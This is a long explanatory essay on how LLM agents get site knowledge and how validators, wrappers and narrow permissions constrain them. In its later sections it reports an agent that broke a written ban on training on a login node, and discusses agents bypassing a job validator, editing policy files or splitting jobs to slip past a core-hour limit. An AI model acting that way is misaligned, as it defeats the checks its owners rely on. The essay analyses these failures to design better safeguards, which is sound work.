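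Each change had to pass a test in simulation before it reached the machine. This protects against many bad suggestions but may be weaker against a bad sensor, because the simulation is based partly on the machine's own past measurements. If the tension sensor had always read too low, the simulation could contain the same error, and a setting that stretches the material too far could pass the test. The researchers also take the equipment's specifications into account, which would limit this error but might not remove it.

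*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) tests agents in a simplified grid world, where they have only a partial, noisy view and each scan or measurement counts against them. The rules and the agents' own abilities can also change during the task. The paper reports a clear gap between how well the five state-of-the-art models tested solved the task under ordinary conditions and how well they coped with these difficulties. Agents in the grid can get a better measurement when they need one, but an agent in the greenhouse can do so only if someone has installed a second thermometer.

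### Adjusting reliance to a model's record

Engineers have long built dependable systems from unreliable sensors by tracking how well each one performs. Samani and Atkeson propose treating language models the same way. In the greenhouse, a control program could keep a record of the agent's decisions and use it to change

- whether the agent or an ordinary thermostat controls the heating
- how much weight the agent's temperature estimate gets
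- when to ask the agent for a new decision
- how often to check its decisions
- how long a decision remains in force
- which settings the agent may choose

Each of these requires an alternative. The program can rely less on the agent only if a thermostat can take over or there is a way to check what the agent does.

The check's own reliability also needs to be measured. Samani and Atkeson cite an experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues in which GPT-4 checked 100 plans for rearranging blocks. It accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans and rejected one of the 55 valid ones. A robot that relied on this check would therefore run 100 checks to avoid only seven invalid plans, and would lose one valid plan.

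A record can also go out of date, for instance after a change of model. Suppose the greenhouse agent has made 90 good decisions out of 100, and then an update causes ten bad ones in a row. Its overall average is still 90 out of 110, or 82 percent. If the program instead multiplies the old score by 0.9 after each decision and adds 0.1 for a good one, the score falls from 0.9 to

0.9 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.31

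The program detects the problem much sooner this way, but because the score depends mostly on the last 20 or so decisions, a short run of bad luck can also lower it.

Samani and Atkeson warn that a program learns only from the decisions it uses or checks. It won't detect a decline if it has stopped checking the agent because of a good record, or an improvement if it has stopped using the agent because of a poor one. They recommend continuing to check a random sample of decisions and occasionally trying the alternatives.

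The evidence for this approach is still limited, and much of it comes from optimisation rather than from control of machinery. One program, BORA, searched for good experimental settings and requested suggestions from a language model only when the search stalled. It requested them sooner if earlier suggestions had worked well. The best values it found were up to 67 percent higher than those of an optimiser that relied on the model alone. Another program, CALIPER, tested the model's suggestions against measurements and stopped using them when they didn't help. When the suggestions were good, it did as well as a version that always used them, and it did better when they were bad.

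In a physical system, the record is only as accurate as the measurements it is based on. Samani and Atkeson note that these measurements can be noisy, delayed or incomplete. Suppose the greenhouse agent correctly concludes that T2 has drifted and turns on the heating at 21 °C. If the program checks decisions against T2, which reads 25 °C, it records a mistake. Once it has recorded enough correct decisions as mistakes, it hands control to a thermostat that follows T2, and the heating stays off.

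## Why a larger context window does not supply missing facts

Some current models can take in about a million tokens at once, or a few thousand pages of text. The extra room helps an agent only if the fact it needs gets into the context. A larger window would not have helped the agent keep the greenhouse warm, for example, because the agent's only temperature reading came from a thermometer that had drifted.

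### Four ways to miss a fact

Suppose an agent has to delete unused storage volumes in staging. It finds a token in a settings file and is about to use it. The token also works in production, so a mistaken command could delete live data. The agent might fail to take this into account for any of four reasons:

1. Nobody recorded the fact. The engineer who created the token knows that it reaches production but never wrote this down, and the hosting service has no command that shows what a token permits.
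2. Somebody recorded the fact, but the agent didn't fetch it. The team's wiki has a page about tokens that the agent never opens.
3. The agent fetched the fact, but the harness didn't deliver it. The harness passes on only the first 6,000 characters of the wiki page, and the warning comes later.
4. The harness delivered the fact, but the model didn't use it. The warning is in the context, and the agent uses the token anyway.

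A larger context window doesn't help if a fact was never recorded. It can help if the agent didn't open the right wiki page, because a developer with enough room can put the whole wiki into the context at the start, so the agent no longer has to pick a page. It also helps if the harness shortened a page because the window was nearly full, but not if the harness cuts every result at a fixed length. The harness that Sehgal and colleagues studied had a fixed limit of this kind, and it cut a third of its tool results while the window was almost empty. If the model ignores a warning that is already in its context, a larger window may make things worse by surrounding the warning with more text.

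The position paper *Context Scaling* (Qiu, 2026) divides these failures similarly. A fact can be out of the system's reach, be distorted in a summary, be left out when the model's context is selected, or reach the model and have no effect. The first category covers both facts that nobody recorded and recorded facts that the agent can't access. Separating the two is useful because an administrator can give an agent access to a wiki in a minute, but access doesn't help if the wiki has no page on the subject.

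Unrecorded facts are probably common. Wedel (2025), in *Contextual Memory Intelligence*, argues that organisations tend to keep records of their decisions but forget the reasons, circumstances and rejected alternatives. A planning meeting might produce a document that states what the managers decided but not why, and nobody updates it when the assumptions behind it change. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often this happens.

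### Two situations with the same context

The argument that a larger window can't supply a missing fact has four premises:

1. The model's weights are fixed, so the agent's choice depends only on its context, as in the formula aₜ = π(Cₜ).
2. If two states of the world produce the same context, the agent therefore has the same basis for action in both.
3. If the two states require different actions, no single choice is right in both.
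4. A larger window can change the choice only if it changes the text in the context.

It follows that if the harness supplies the same text in both states, the agent can't tell them apart, however large the window is.

In state A, the token works only in staging, and the agent should use it to finish the job. In state B, the token also reaches production, and the agent should leave it alone. The task, the settings file and the token itself look identical in both. An agent that uses the token is right in A and wrong in B, and an agent that refuses is wrong in A and right in B. If the model samples its output, it may use the token with some probability q. Its chance of error is then 1 − q in state A and q in state B, and the two add up to

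(1 − q) + q = 1

for any value of q. The agent can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

A more capable model can weigh the risk of using a dangerous access token against the risk of refusing a harmless one more sensibly. If three in a hundred tokens of unknown scope reach production, and deleting production data is a disaster, the model may decide never to use such a token. Over a hundred jobs, it then avoids all three disasters but leaves 97 harmless jobs unfinished, because it still can't tell which three tokens are dangerous.

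Each premise has limits. The model's weights contain general knowledge, such as the fact that many services issue tokens with broad permissions, but that knowledge is the same in A and B. The second premise holds strictly only when the two contexts are identical, and real situations often leave small clues, such as a production engineer's comment in the settings file or a real customer's name in a listing. A larger window can hold more of these clues, and a capable model is more likely to notice them. The third premise fails if some action is acceptable in both states, such as checking what the token permits before using it.

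### Looking the fact up

A capable agent with tools has this option. If the hosting service has a command that lists an access token's permissions, the agent can run it in either state. The command returns different text in A and B, so the contexts are no longer the same and the agent can choose correctly. The output might be only 50 tokens long, so even a small window would be enough.

This works when a tool can return the fact and the agent suspects that the fact matters. If no tool can return it, the agent has to ask a person. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as asking focused questions when the answer could change the outcome and waiting for the user's reply before consequential decisions. That should help if the person knows the answer. The founder of PocketOS believed that his token could only manage domains, so if the agent had asked him about it, he would have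 confidently given the wrong answer.

It is harder to ensure that an agent suspects a fact matters. Deciding to look something up is itself an action, so it also depends on the context. If nothing in the context gives the agent a reason to question the token, it will check only out of habit, either from its training or because its instructions require a check before every deletion. A fixed habit is a good solution here, since checking is right in both A and B and is usually a minor burden compared with an outage. Stronger models may well have better habits, so the reply that capable agents will find the facts themselves is partly right. It is weakest for facts specific to one organisation, because general training gives the model little reason to expect them.

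An agent can also miss facts when it searches its own history. In *Context as an Environment*, Lin, Ang and colleagues (2026) describe Scroll, a system that keeps the complete record of a session outside the context and lets the agent search it by writing short programs. They point out that a search recovers only what the agent thinks to ask for, so Scroll leaves a short headline in the context for each passage it removes, to let the agent know the passage exists.

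Ruan, Peng and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach in *Folio*. In their example, an agent exports a table of 900 rows, and the harness later replaces the table in the context with a single line and a reference number. The agent can use the number to look up one row or count all 900 without reloading the whole table. Ruan and colleagues note that this method can't recover anything a tool never returned or the harness never saved. The saved table also shows the data as it was when exported, and the data may have changed since.

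### LOCA-bench

Agents also stop looking too early when there is a lot to read. *LOCA-bench*, published in February 2026, tests this by giving agents the same instructions with increasing amounts of material. In one task, the agent has to collect the dates of all final exams from a university's course website and from emails, and enter them in a spreadsheet. A program generates the courses, announcements and messages, so the researchers can add as many as they like. They measure the amount of material by running scripts that fetch everything an agent would need to read, then counting the tokens.

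The benchmark has 15 such tasks at seven sizes, from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Each task has five versions at each size, for 75 runs per size. The agents work with local imitations of services such as email and an online shop. A script checks the final result and marks each run as a success or a failure. The table shows the success rates of four of the seven models tested.

| Model | Context window | 8K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
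|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200K | 96.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 400K | 72.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050K | 64.0% | 36.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 130K | 78.7% | 45.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |

Some of the decline occurred because the context windows were too small. Opus and DeepSeek couldn't hold all the material at the largest size, and when a run exceeded the window, the harness dropped the oldest text. At 128K, Opus's runs averaged 433,000 tokens, more than twice its window, partly because it had to fetch dropped results again. A larger window would probably have helped Opus.

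Gemini's window could have held four times the largest set of material, but its success rate fell almost as low. At 128K, its runs averaged only 101,000 tokens, about a tenth of its window, so it probably left some of the material unread. Most models behaved this way. Beyond 96K, the number of tool calls hardly rose, although the amount of material kept growing.

In one run, an agent had to list every product in an online shop that met certain criteria. It fetched the first page of the catalogue, found that none of its 100 products qualified, and stopped with the output file empty, although the shop had more than 200 products. The paper suggests that the length of the page led the model to treat it as the whole catalogue. In terms of the four cases, the agent didn't fetch the fact, although it had the tool to do so and room in its context window.

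Other runs failed because the model didn't use text that was already in its context. One task told the agent to follow the format of an existing file and not to change the column names. The agent didn't act on this instruction, so it never opened the file to get the column names and made up its own.

Agents did better when they could write a program that called the tools, went through all the pages and returned only the result. At 128K, this raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 38.7 to 49.3 percent and DeepSeek's from 10.7 to 24.0 percent, and shortened their runs. Such a program doesn't stop after the first 100 products, and it leaves the model less text to read.

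As the material grows, the agent has more work to do, even though its instructions stay the same. A larger university has more exams to enter, and one wrong entry fails the run. If an agent enters each exam correctly 99 percent of the time, it completes a list of ten without error in 90 percent of runs, but a list of 100 in 37 percent. The success rate would fall like this even if long contexts had no effect on the model.

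Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from that of context length. In the main comparison, nine models performed sequences of simple operations, such as updating account balances. The models received the operations one at a time with the full history, one at a time with a shortened history, or all in one message. With each doubling of the number of operations, the log-odds of success fell by 0.44 with the full history and by 0.40 with a single message, a difference that could be due to chance. With the shortened history, they fell by 0.69. Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, not the length of the context. However, the shortened history may have left out notes the models needed, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the two effects. The tasks were also artificial, and the models, which include GPT-4o-mini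 and Claude 3 Haiku, are now old. The result is still a reason not to cut an agent's history just to keep it short.

### Results in autumn 2026

The newest models are much better at finding things in long texts. OpenAI's MRCR test hides several similar passages in a long conversation and asks the model to reproduce a particular one. With eight such passages, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5 percent on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 73.8 percent on texts of 512,000 to one million tokens, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100 and 96.3 percent. OpenAI ran these tests itself and lists scores only for its own models.

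A newer model isn't necessarily better at using a long context. According to the technology site allthings.how, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3 percent on the same kind of test at a million tokens, while its successor, Opus 4.7, scored 32.2 percent. Opus 4.7 was still better at most coding tasks.

The best LOCA-bench score at 256K has also risen, from 21.3 percent of tasks in February to 86.7 percent for Qwen3.8-Max with Scroll. Both the model and the harness changed, so this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. The experiment by Ruan and colleagues isolates the effect of the harness better because it used only one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model solved 66 of 75 LOCA-bench tasks with Folio and 49 to 59 with four other harnesses, so better context management added 7 to 17 solved tasks.

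If the harness only keeps adding to the history, success still falls as the history grows. *Beyond Memory* (2026) found that success generally fell between 8K and 256K tokens with all three models it tested. Its own method keeps a description of the task's current state and updates it after each observation. With this method, success stayed roughly level from 96K to 256K tokens, and at 256K it was 11 to 16 points higher than with the best alternative.

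Whether a long context still causes trouble depends largely on the task. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that frontier models have largely mastered RULER, the standard long-context test, but not the newer OOLONG, which requires combining information from many parts of a text. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 on texts of 128,000 tokens and more. Several did well at first, but every model's scores collapsed when the researchers made the questions harder. These models are a generation or more behind GPT-6 Astra, which may do better.

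### Finding a fact and acting on it

A high score on a retrieval test doesn't show that an agent will use a fact at the right moment, because the test question identifies what to look for. The agent with the token is told only to delete unused volumes, so it has to connect the wiki's warning about the token with the command by itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same difficulty in the tests of outdated memories. It usually recognised a change when asked about it directly, but often missed it when the question assumed the old fact was still true.

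Before 2026, agents often lost track of information they already had. The review *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which web agents completed 40 to 50 percent of tasks with a short history but fewer than 10 percent of the same tasks within a long one. The information they needed was still in the context window. They mostly failed because they forgot the goal or repeated the same steps, not because they couldn't find a fact.

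Newer models can still cut their work short when warned that they are near their context limit. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) gave four models limited contexts and warned them as they approached the limit. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, Claude Opus 5.5 usually responded to the first warning by giving its answer. The other models mostly summarised their history and carried on.

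A developer can test whether an agent uses a fact by running it with and without that fact. Qiu defines the value of a piece of context as the difference it makes to the average outcome:

ΔU = E[U | c] − E[U | c without the piece]

Here U is a score for how well the run went, E is the average over many runs, and c is the full context. Suppose a developer runs the agent 40 times with a token that reaches production, 20 times with the warning and 20 times without. A run scores 1 if the agent leaves the token alone and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent leaves the token alone in 8 of 20 runs either way, ΔU is zero, and a better search tool that delivers the warning more often won't help. If the warning raises that number from 8 to 19, ΔU is 0.55, and the developer should make sure the agent always gets the warning.

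### When everything fits

Larger windows are most useful when they remove the need to search. In the online shop, the agent broke the refund job because its search skipped the settings file `refunds.yaml`. If the whole repository is 300,000 tokens, the harness can put all of it into the context, so the agent has the file without searching for it. It still has to notice that the file names the function the agent is changing, but the newest models are good at finding such connections in a long text. Similarly, a cluster's 200-page manual, at perhaps 100,000 tokens, could be included in the context of every agent that prepares jobs there.

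A larger context window also helps agents that work for a long time. *EdgeBench* (2026) compared two versions of Claude Opus 4.8, one with a window of 200,000 tokens and one with a million, on 42 long tasks. The version with the larger window scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve, even though both could save notes and files outside the context.

Devoto and colleagues found larger gains when the context limit was small. When the harness summarised the history automatically, Kimi K3 answered 41 percent of questions about US government finances with a limit of 32,000 tokens and 52 percent with 64,000. Letting a model decide what to summarise can partly make up for a small window. This raised GPT-6.1 Sol's score at 32,000 tokens from 21 to 56 percent, but the benefit shrank as the limit rose. Summarising too early also lowered scores. With limits of 128,000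 tokens or more, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about eight points lower when they managed their own context without instructions to wait until it was nearly full.

Many repositories are too large for even the largest windows. Those in SWE-bench Verified have almost 3,900 files on average, so a window of a million tokens holds about 256 tokens per file, or roughly 25 lines of code. Cost is another limit, because the harness sends the whole context to the model at every step. OpenAI's standard price for GPT-6 Astra is $10 per million input tokens, so a context of 300,000 tokens costs $3 per step, or $150 for a run of 50 steps, before any discount for text the service has already processed. The copy of the repository in the context also goes out of date as soon as someone edits a file. More text isn't always better either, as the long notes on database layouts showed.

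A context window large enough to hold the whole repository still wouldn't contain the accountants' unwritten rule about rounding. A capable model might detect the pattern in the existing code, but the code wouldn't show whether the pattern was a rule or just a habit.

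## Writing site knowledge down and checking actions against it

The accountants' rule about rounding can affect an agent's work only if somebody writes it down or builds it into a check. The same is true of much infrastructure context, the facts about hardware, permissions, limits and site rules that a project's own files don't contain. An agent can read such facts in written instructions, or get some of them from live queries, which are commands that return a system's current state. A validator is ordinary program code that compares a proposed action with fixed rules before the action runs, so it can stop a mistake even if the agent hasn't been given the rule. Narrow permissions can also stop mistakes, because the system blocks any action outside them.

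| | Written instructions | Live queries | Validators and narrow permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Rules, reasons and known problems, including those no command returns | Time limits, free space, remaining credit | Limits on what the agent may do |
| Who maintains it | The project team or the site's staff | The system supplies the answer, and its administrators maintain the command | Whoever owns the system or the account |
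| Failure it addresses | Incomplete information | Stale information | Wrong actions from any cause, if a rule covers them |
| How it breaks | The text goes out of date, or the agent doesn't follow it | The agent doesn't run the query, or misreads the answer | The rules have gaps or block legitimate work, or the agent takes another route |

### One job request

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to rerun the flood simulation with a new river map on 128 processor cores, and to keep the results for a paper next year. The agent estimates that the run will take 20 hours. The research group has a site profile with these made-up lines:

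```
Updated 12 August 2026
- Compile on a compute node. The login node has a newer processor.
- Partition "batch" has a 24-hour limit.
- The site deletes scratch files after 30 days. Keep results in /project.
- Runs above 2,000 core-hours need the project leader's approval.
```

Because of the profile, the agent compiles the program for the right processor and saves the results where they will still exist next year. It might never have found the storage rule by itself, because no command on this cluster returns it.

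But the profile is also out of date. In September, the administrators cut the limit for `batch` to 12 hours. An agent that trusts the profile requests 20 hours, and the job may wait in the queue forever. If the agent runs `sinfo` first, it sees the new limit. The simulation can save its state and continue later, so the agent splits the run into two jobs of 10 hours each.

A core-hour is one core running for one hour, so the whole run uses 128 cores × 20 hours = 2,560 core-hours and needs approval. Each half uses 1,280. A validator that checks each request separately against the 2,000 core-hour limit would have held the 20-hour job for approval even if the agent had never read the profile, but it accepts both halves. To enforce the rule as intended, it would have to add up the core-hours of all the jobs in a run.

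Diamond Agent, the system that chooses between supercomputers, already combines live queries with fixed rules. But an agent with both still could not account for the 30-day limit on scratch files unless somebody had programmed that limit in.

### Do instruction files help coding agents?

Most of the evidence on written instructions comes from repository files such as `AGENTS.md`. Two experiments in 2026 found no clear increase in the number of tasks that agents solved with these files.

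Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four combinations of agent and model, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2. They used 300 tasks from popular repositories and 138 from 12 less well-known ones whose developers had written instruction files. Files that the agents generated lowered the success rate by an average of 0.5 percent on the first set and 2 percent on the second. The developers' files raised it by 2.4 percent. None of these differences was statistically significant, though the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Generated files increased costs by 20 to 23 percent, and developers' files by up to 19 percent.

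The agents did follow the files. They used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains the extra cost. Many of the files contained an overview of the repository, but the overviews didn't help agents reach the relevant code any sooner, probably because an agent can list the folders itself. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only instructions that the repository doesn't already contain, such as unusual conventions.

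In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on tasks from three repositories with no instruction file, with the whole file in the prompt, or with a set of pages to open when needed. Claude Code's success rate was between 53 and 56 percent in all three conditions. Codex's was between 53 and 59 percent, and was highest with no file. With 17 tasks, the experiment had only a 57 percent chance of detecting a 30-point difference.

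One result does suggest a use for such files. One repository's file includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per run without the warning, 2.44 times with the file in the prompt, and 1.67 times with the separate pages. Its runs were also about a quarter shorter with either the file or the pages. But Khatri found this pattern only when looking through the results afterwards, it rests on five tasks at most, and Codex's running times hardly changed.

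Both experiments measured success by whether the code passed tests. Breaking a rule like the accountants' doesn't make any test fail, so this measure can't show the rule's benefit. For the 138 tasks from less well-known repositories, a model with access to the human solution had also written detailed task descriptions, so the agents probably had more of the information they needed than an ordinary request would give them. And when Khatri examined runs that had narrowly failed, the cause was usually a programming mistake, not a missing fact. The results are a good reason to leave out general descriptions of the code, but they provide little evidence on whether to include facts that an agent can't find by itself. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly concludes that teams shouldn't assume a standing file is beneficial, but that narrow rules against specific failures may still be worthwhile.

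A rule helps only if it reaches the agent. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes several that load a subfolder's instruction file only when the agent reads a file inside that subfolder. This saves tokens, but if the online shop's programmers write "all rounding belongs in this folder" in `payments/AGENTS.md`, an agent that opens only files in `shipping` never receives the rule. The rule therefore belongs in the top-level file. Another agent, Hermes, scans each instruction file for signs of prompt injection and blocks the whole file if it finds any, so a file that quotes an attack to warn about it might not load.

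Even a rule that reaches the agent may have less effect later. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites an experiment by McMillan in which agents followed instructions less well as a session went on.

### Better context with the same model

*AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (Bousetouane, July 2026) tested a broader change than adding one file. The study used agents for customer support, healthcare claims and legal drafting, running GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8. It kept the model fixed and compared three contexts. The poor context had a vague description of the agent's role and little information about its tools or subject. The structured context described the role and tools clearly and added reference material. The hardened context also included rules about when to refuse, ask for confirmation or refer a case to a person. The study covered 300 conversations of 25 turns each, and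 scores are out of 10.

| | Poor | Structured | Hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 3.15 | 5.49 | 5.16 |
| Safety score | 3.15 | 4.95 | 4.80 |
| Critical failures per conversation | 4.11 | 1.33 | 1.56 |
| Context overhead per call, in tokens | 392 | 732 | 1,010 |

The structured context did much better than the poor one. The additional rules in the hardened context brought no further gain, and most scores fell slightly. Bousetouane suggests that these rules made the agents more cautious, so the agents completed less of the work. Extra caution could explain a lower overall score, but it doesn't easily explain why safety fell and critical failures increased. The differences between the structured and hardened contexts are small and may be due to chance.

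Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, which develops tools to evaluate agents, and a related company, ProofAI LLC, supported the study. The project's own software put the agents under pressure and scored both their contexts and their behaviour. An independent replication would be valuable, though none of this makes the results wrong. The study also can't show which improvement mattered, because the structured context changed several things at once. For example, the quality of the reference material correlated with resistance to made-up claims (r = 0.63), but the poor context was bad in almost every respect, so other differences could have produced much of that correlation.

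### A written ban and a wrapper script

An agent can also break a rule that its instructions state clearly. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes one agent that spent ten weeks designing an image recognition model on a shared cluster, submitting about 150 training jobs. Its written brief prohibited training on the login node, but the agent broke this rule early in the project. The paper reports a single violation in one passage and two attempts in another.

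The researchers then installed a wrapper script, a program that runs in place of another command and either blocks it or passes it on. This one rejected training commands issued outside a Slurm job. Such a script can be very short, since it only has to check whether `SLURM_JOB_ID` is set. Safdar and Saadeldin list the problem as fixed.

It is unclear why the agent broke the rule. The ban may have been missing from its context at that moment, or the agent may have ignored it. Repeating the instruction might help in the first case but not in the second, whereas the wrapper works in both. However, the wrapper covers only the commands it replaces. If an agent could start the same training program with a different command, the rule would again depend on the agent's cooperation.

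The same project also needed a wrapper for a live query of job status, because the agent sometimes mistook queued jobs for running ones and then misinterpreted the results. The researchers replaced the scheduler's long output with "queued", "running" or "finished". This removed the ambiguity but also hid the scheduler's reason for a wait, which was the only sign that the 36-hour flood simulation would never start. The wrapper would be safer if it also returned that reason.

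### ASCEND

*ASCEND* (Liu, Herath and Petersen, 2026) combines all three approaches in a system that lets a researcher use an agent on a laptop to run work on computing clusters. For sites the system already supports, the agent reads instruction documents that describe how to start jobs, which software to load and what common failures look like. Each type of job at each site has its own document, which a person reviews before use.

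At a new site, the user can supply the official guide and policies. In its first session, the agent combines these with live checks of the scheduler, storage quotas and available software, and writes a dated site profile. It reads this profile at the start of each later session. If nobody reviews the profile, the agent carries any misunderstanding from the first session into all the later ones.

Two of the paper's cases involve facts worth recording in such a profile. On one cluster, the agent found that a recent version of the Python library numpy wouldn't load on the login node because the node's processor was too old, so the agent moved the work to the compute nodes. In another case, a request for eight cores yielded only four physical ones because the scheduler counted each core twice. Without the profile, an agent in a new session would have to rediscover both facts.

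ASCEND's validator, `hpcrun`, checks job requests before submission. The researchers tested it with 30 violations they had written themselves, including a forbidden command hidden in an environment variable, an output path outside the permitted folders, and a violation placed after six megabytes of padding. The validator rejected 29 and held the other for a person to approve, because it requested 10 node-hours and the rules allow only 8 without approval.

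The validator also wrongly rejected 3 of 14 legitimate requests. It searches for forbidden text without considering its purpose, so it treats a comment warning against a command the same as the command itself. With only 14 requests, the true rate of false refusals could plausibly be from 8 to 48 percent. A high rate would be dangerous as well as annoying, because users and agents might start submitting jobs without the validator.

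In ASCEND they can easily do so. The agent has ordinary command-line access under the researcher's account, so it can send a job straight to the scheduler with `sbatch`. The researcher also owns the policy files, so the agent may be able to change them. The validator applies its budget limit to each request separately, so it would miss a run split in two, as in the flood example.

None of the paper's four scientific cases used the validator. The agent repaired a fault the researchers had planted, reproduced the published evaluation of a weather model, sped up a program that simulates landslides and similar flows, and found two errors in that program. It submitted the jobs with ordinary scheduler commands while one of the researchers supervised. The cases show that an agent with site instructions can do useful work on a real cluster, but not that the validator makes this work safer. The 29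 rejections also don't show how many violations the validator would catch in normal use.

Liu, Herath and Petersen also compared ASCEND with a general coding agent that had the same model and site documentation. Each agent prepared job submissions for five sets of requirements, twice, and got all ten right. The first version of the grading program had given the general agent only six out of ten because it misread ordinary shell scripts. The researchers would have reported a false 40-point advantage for ASCEND if they hadn't noticed the error. ASCEND received no feedback from the validator during this test, so the comparison doesn't show whether a refusal helps an agent correct its request.

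The tie suggests that clear documentation is often enough for a capable model. But ten attempts are unlikely to reveal a rare failure. An agent that breaks a rule in one of every hundred jobs would have about a 90 percent chance of a perfect score. On the Harvard cluster, people who use agents submitted about four million jobs in less than four weeks, so one violation per hundred jobs would have meant roughly 40,000 violations. A validator is most useful for these rare cases, if every job has to pass through it.

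### Narrow permissions

A permission limit is harder to bypass because it applies inside the system that carries out the action. For example, a token limited to staging would have protected the PocketOS database regardless of what the agent believed about the volume. On a cluster, the administrators could give the agent its own account with a cap on total core-hours. The cap would count both halves of the flood simulation together, which the per-request validator doesn't do.

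Permissions are too coarse to express many rules. An agent allowed to delete last year's test results can often delete this year's final results too if they are in the same folder. If an agent needs to write to scratch storage, no permission setting can make it save a paper's results in `/project` instead. Limiting one token also does little if the agent can find another with broader rights on the same machine.

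A system's owners have to maintain these limits and can misjudge them, as Crane did with the PocketOS token. Testing a limit is more reliable than trusting a description of it. An owner can use the agent's token to try a forbidden but harmless action, such as deleting an empty volume, and see whether the system refuses.

### Keeping written knowledge up to date

The cost of extra tokens is easy to measure and often modest. In the experiments by Gloaguen and colleagues, a developer-written file raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's average cost from $1.15 to $1.30 per task. Maintenance is harder to price because neglecting a file causes no harm until an agent acts on an outdated line.

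Many teams seem to do little to keep their instruction files up to date. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8 percent of the configuration files for AI tools had never changed after their first version. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* cites a different study in which people had edited four out of five instruction sets. The studies probably looked at different kinds of projects, and an edit doesn't show that the rest of a file is still correct.

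Software can find some of the outdated passages. *Codified Context* (2026), which describes a large set of written specifications for agents, reports at least two occasions when outdated documents led agents to write code that conflicted with recent changes. The paper provides a program that keeps a list of which source files each document describes. At the start of a session, the program warns the agent if the code has changed but the document hasn't. The document may still be correct, since most code changes don't affect what it says. Like Concord, the program misses changes outside the repository, such as a shorter time limit on the cluster.

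Agents can maintain some of the records themselves. *ALPHALAB* (Hogan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that keeps a "playbook" of what has worked and failed, and includes it in the context of the agents that plan and run experiments. When too many experiments fail, a supervising agent looks for the cause and corrects a separate file of background knowledge. It saves each correction in git so people can trace and undo it.

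The playbook's benefit is uncertain. In a test in which the system designed small language models, it scored 0.970 with the playbook and 0.994 without it (lower is better), and Hogan and colleagues attribute the difference to the playbook. But the full system, which includes the playbook, averaged 0.994 over five runs, the same score as the single run without it.

Whoever writes a record, a later reader needs enough information to check it again. The line about compiling could look like this:

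```
Rule:       Compile on a compute node
Reason:     The login node supports AVX-512, the compute nodes don't
Source:     lscpu, run on both machines
Checked:    12 August 2026
Conditions: Partition "batch"
Recheck:    After any change of hardware
Owner:      The research group's cluster contact
```

An agent can use the source to repeat the check instead of trusting the result, and the reason to tell when the rule no longer applies. For example, if the site replaces its compute nodes with machines that support AVX-512, the rule is no longer needed, but a reader could not tell this from the rule alone. According to a study cited in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, 74 percent of the instructions in such files give no reason.

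The conditions matter because a finding can be correct in one setting and wrong in another. In Safdar and Saadeldin's project, the agent turned off Mixup, a technique that blends training images, and a similar technique called CutMix. Accuracy rose by 0.68 points on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the agent turned a mild form of Mixup back on and accuracy rose by 0.77 points. These are single runs, so chance may have played a part. But if the agent had noted only "turn off Mixup", that could have misled it on the second dataset. The researchers recommend recording the conditions of every finding and retesting the most important findings when those conditions change.

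The date helps a reader estimate whether the record is still correct. If a fact changes once a year on average, the formula for the age of observations gives a 90 percent chance that it is still valid after about 38 days. If it changes once a month, the chance falls to 90 percent after about three days. A profile with 20 facts that each change independently about once a year has only a 12 percent chance of being completely correct after 38 days. One date at the top of the file is not very informative, because somebody may have updated one line that day without checking the others.

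It is better to look up values that change often than to store them. Instead of "24-hour limit", the profile could contain the instruction "run `sinfo` for the time limit", which would have remained correct in September. The same applies to validators. A validator with its own copy of the old limit accepts a 20-hour job that can't start, and if the site later raises the limit to 48 hours, the validator rejects jobs that would run. A validator that queries the scheduler for the limit avoids both errors.

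An agent can't look up the accountants' rounding rule by running a command, so the written record of it depends on a named owner to keep it current. The programmers can write the rule down, but only the accountants can confirm that it still holds, and somebody has to ask them.
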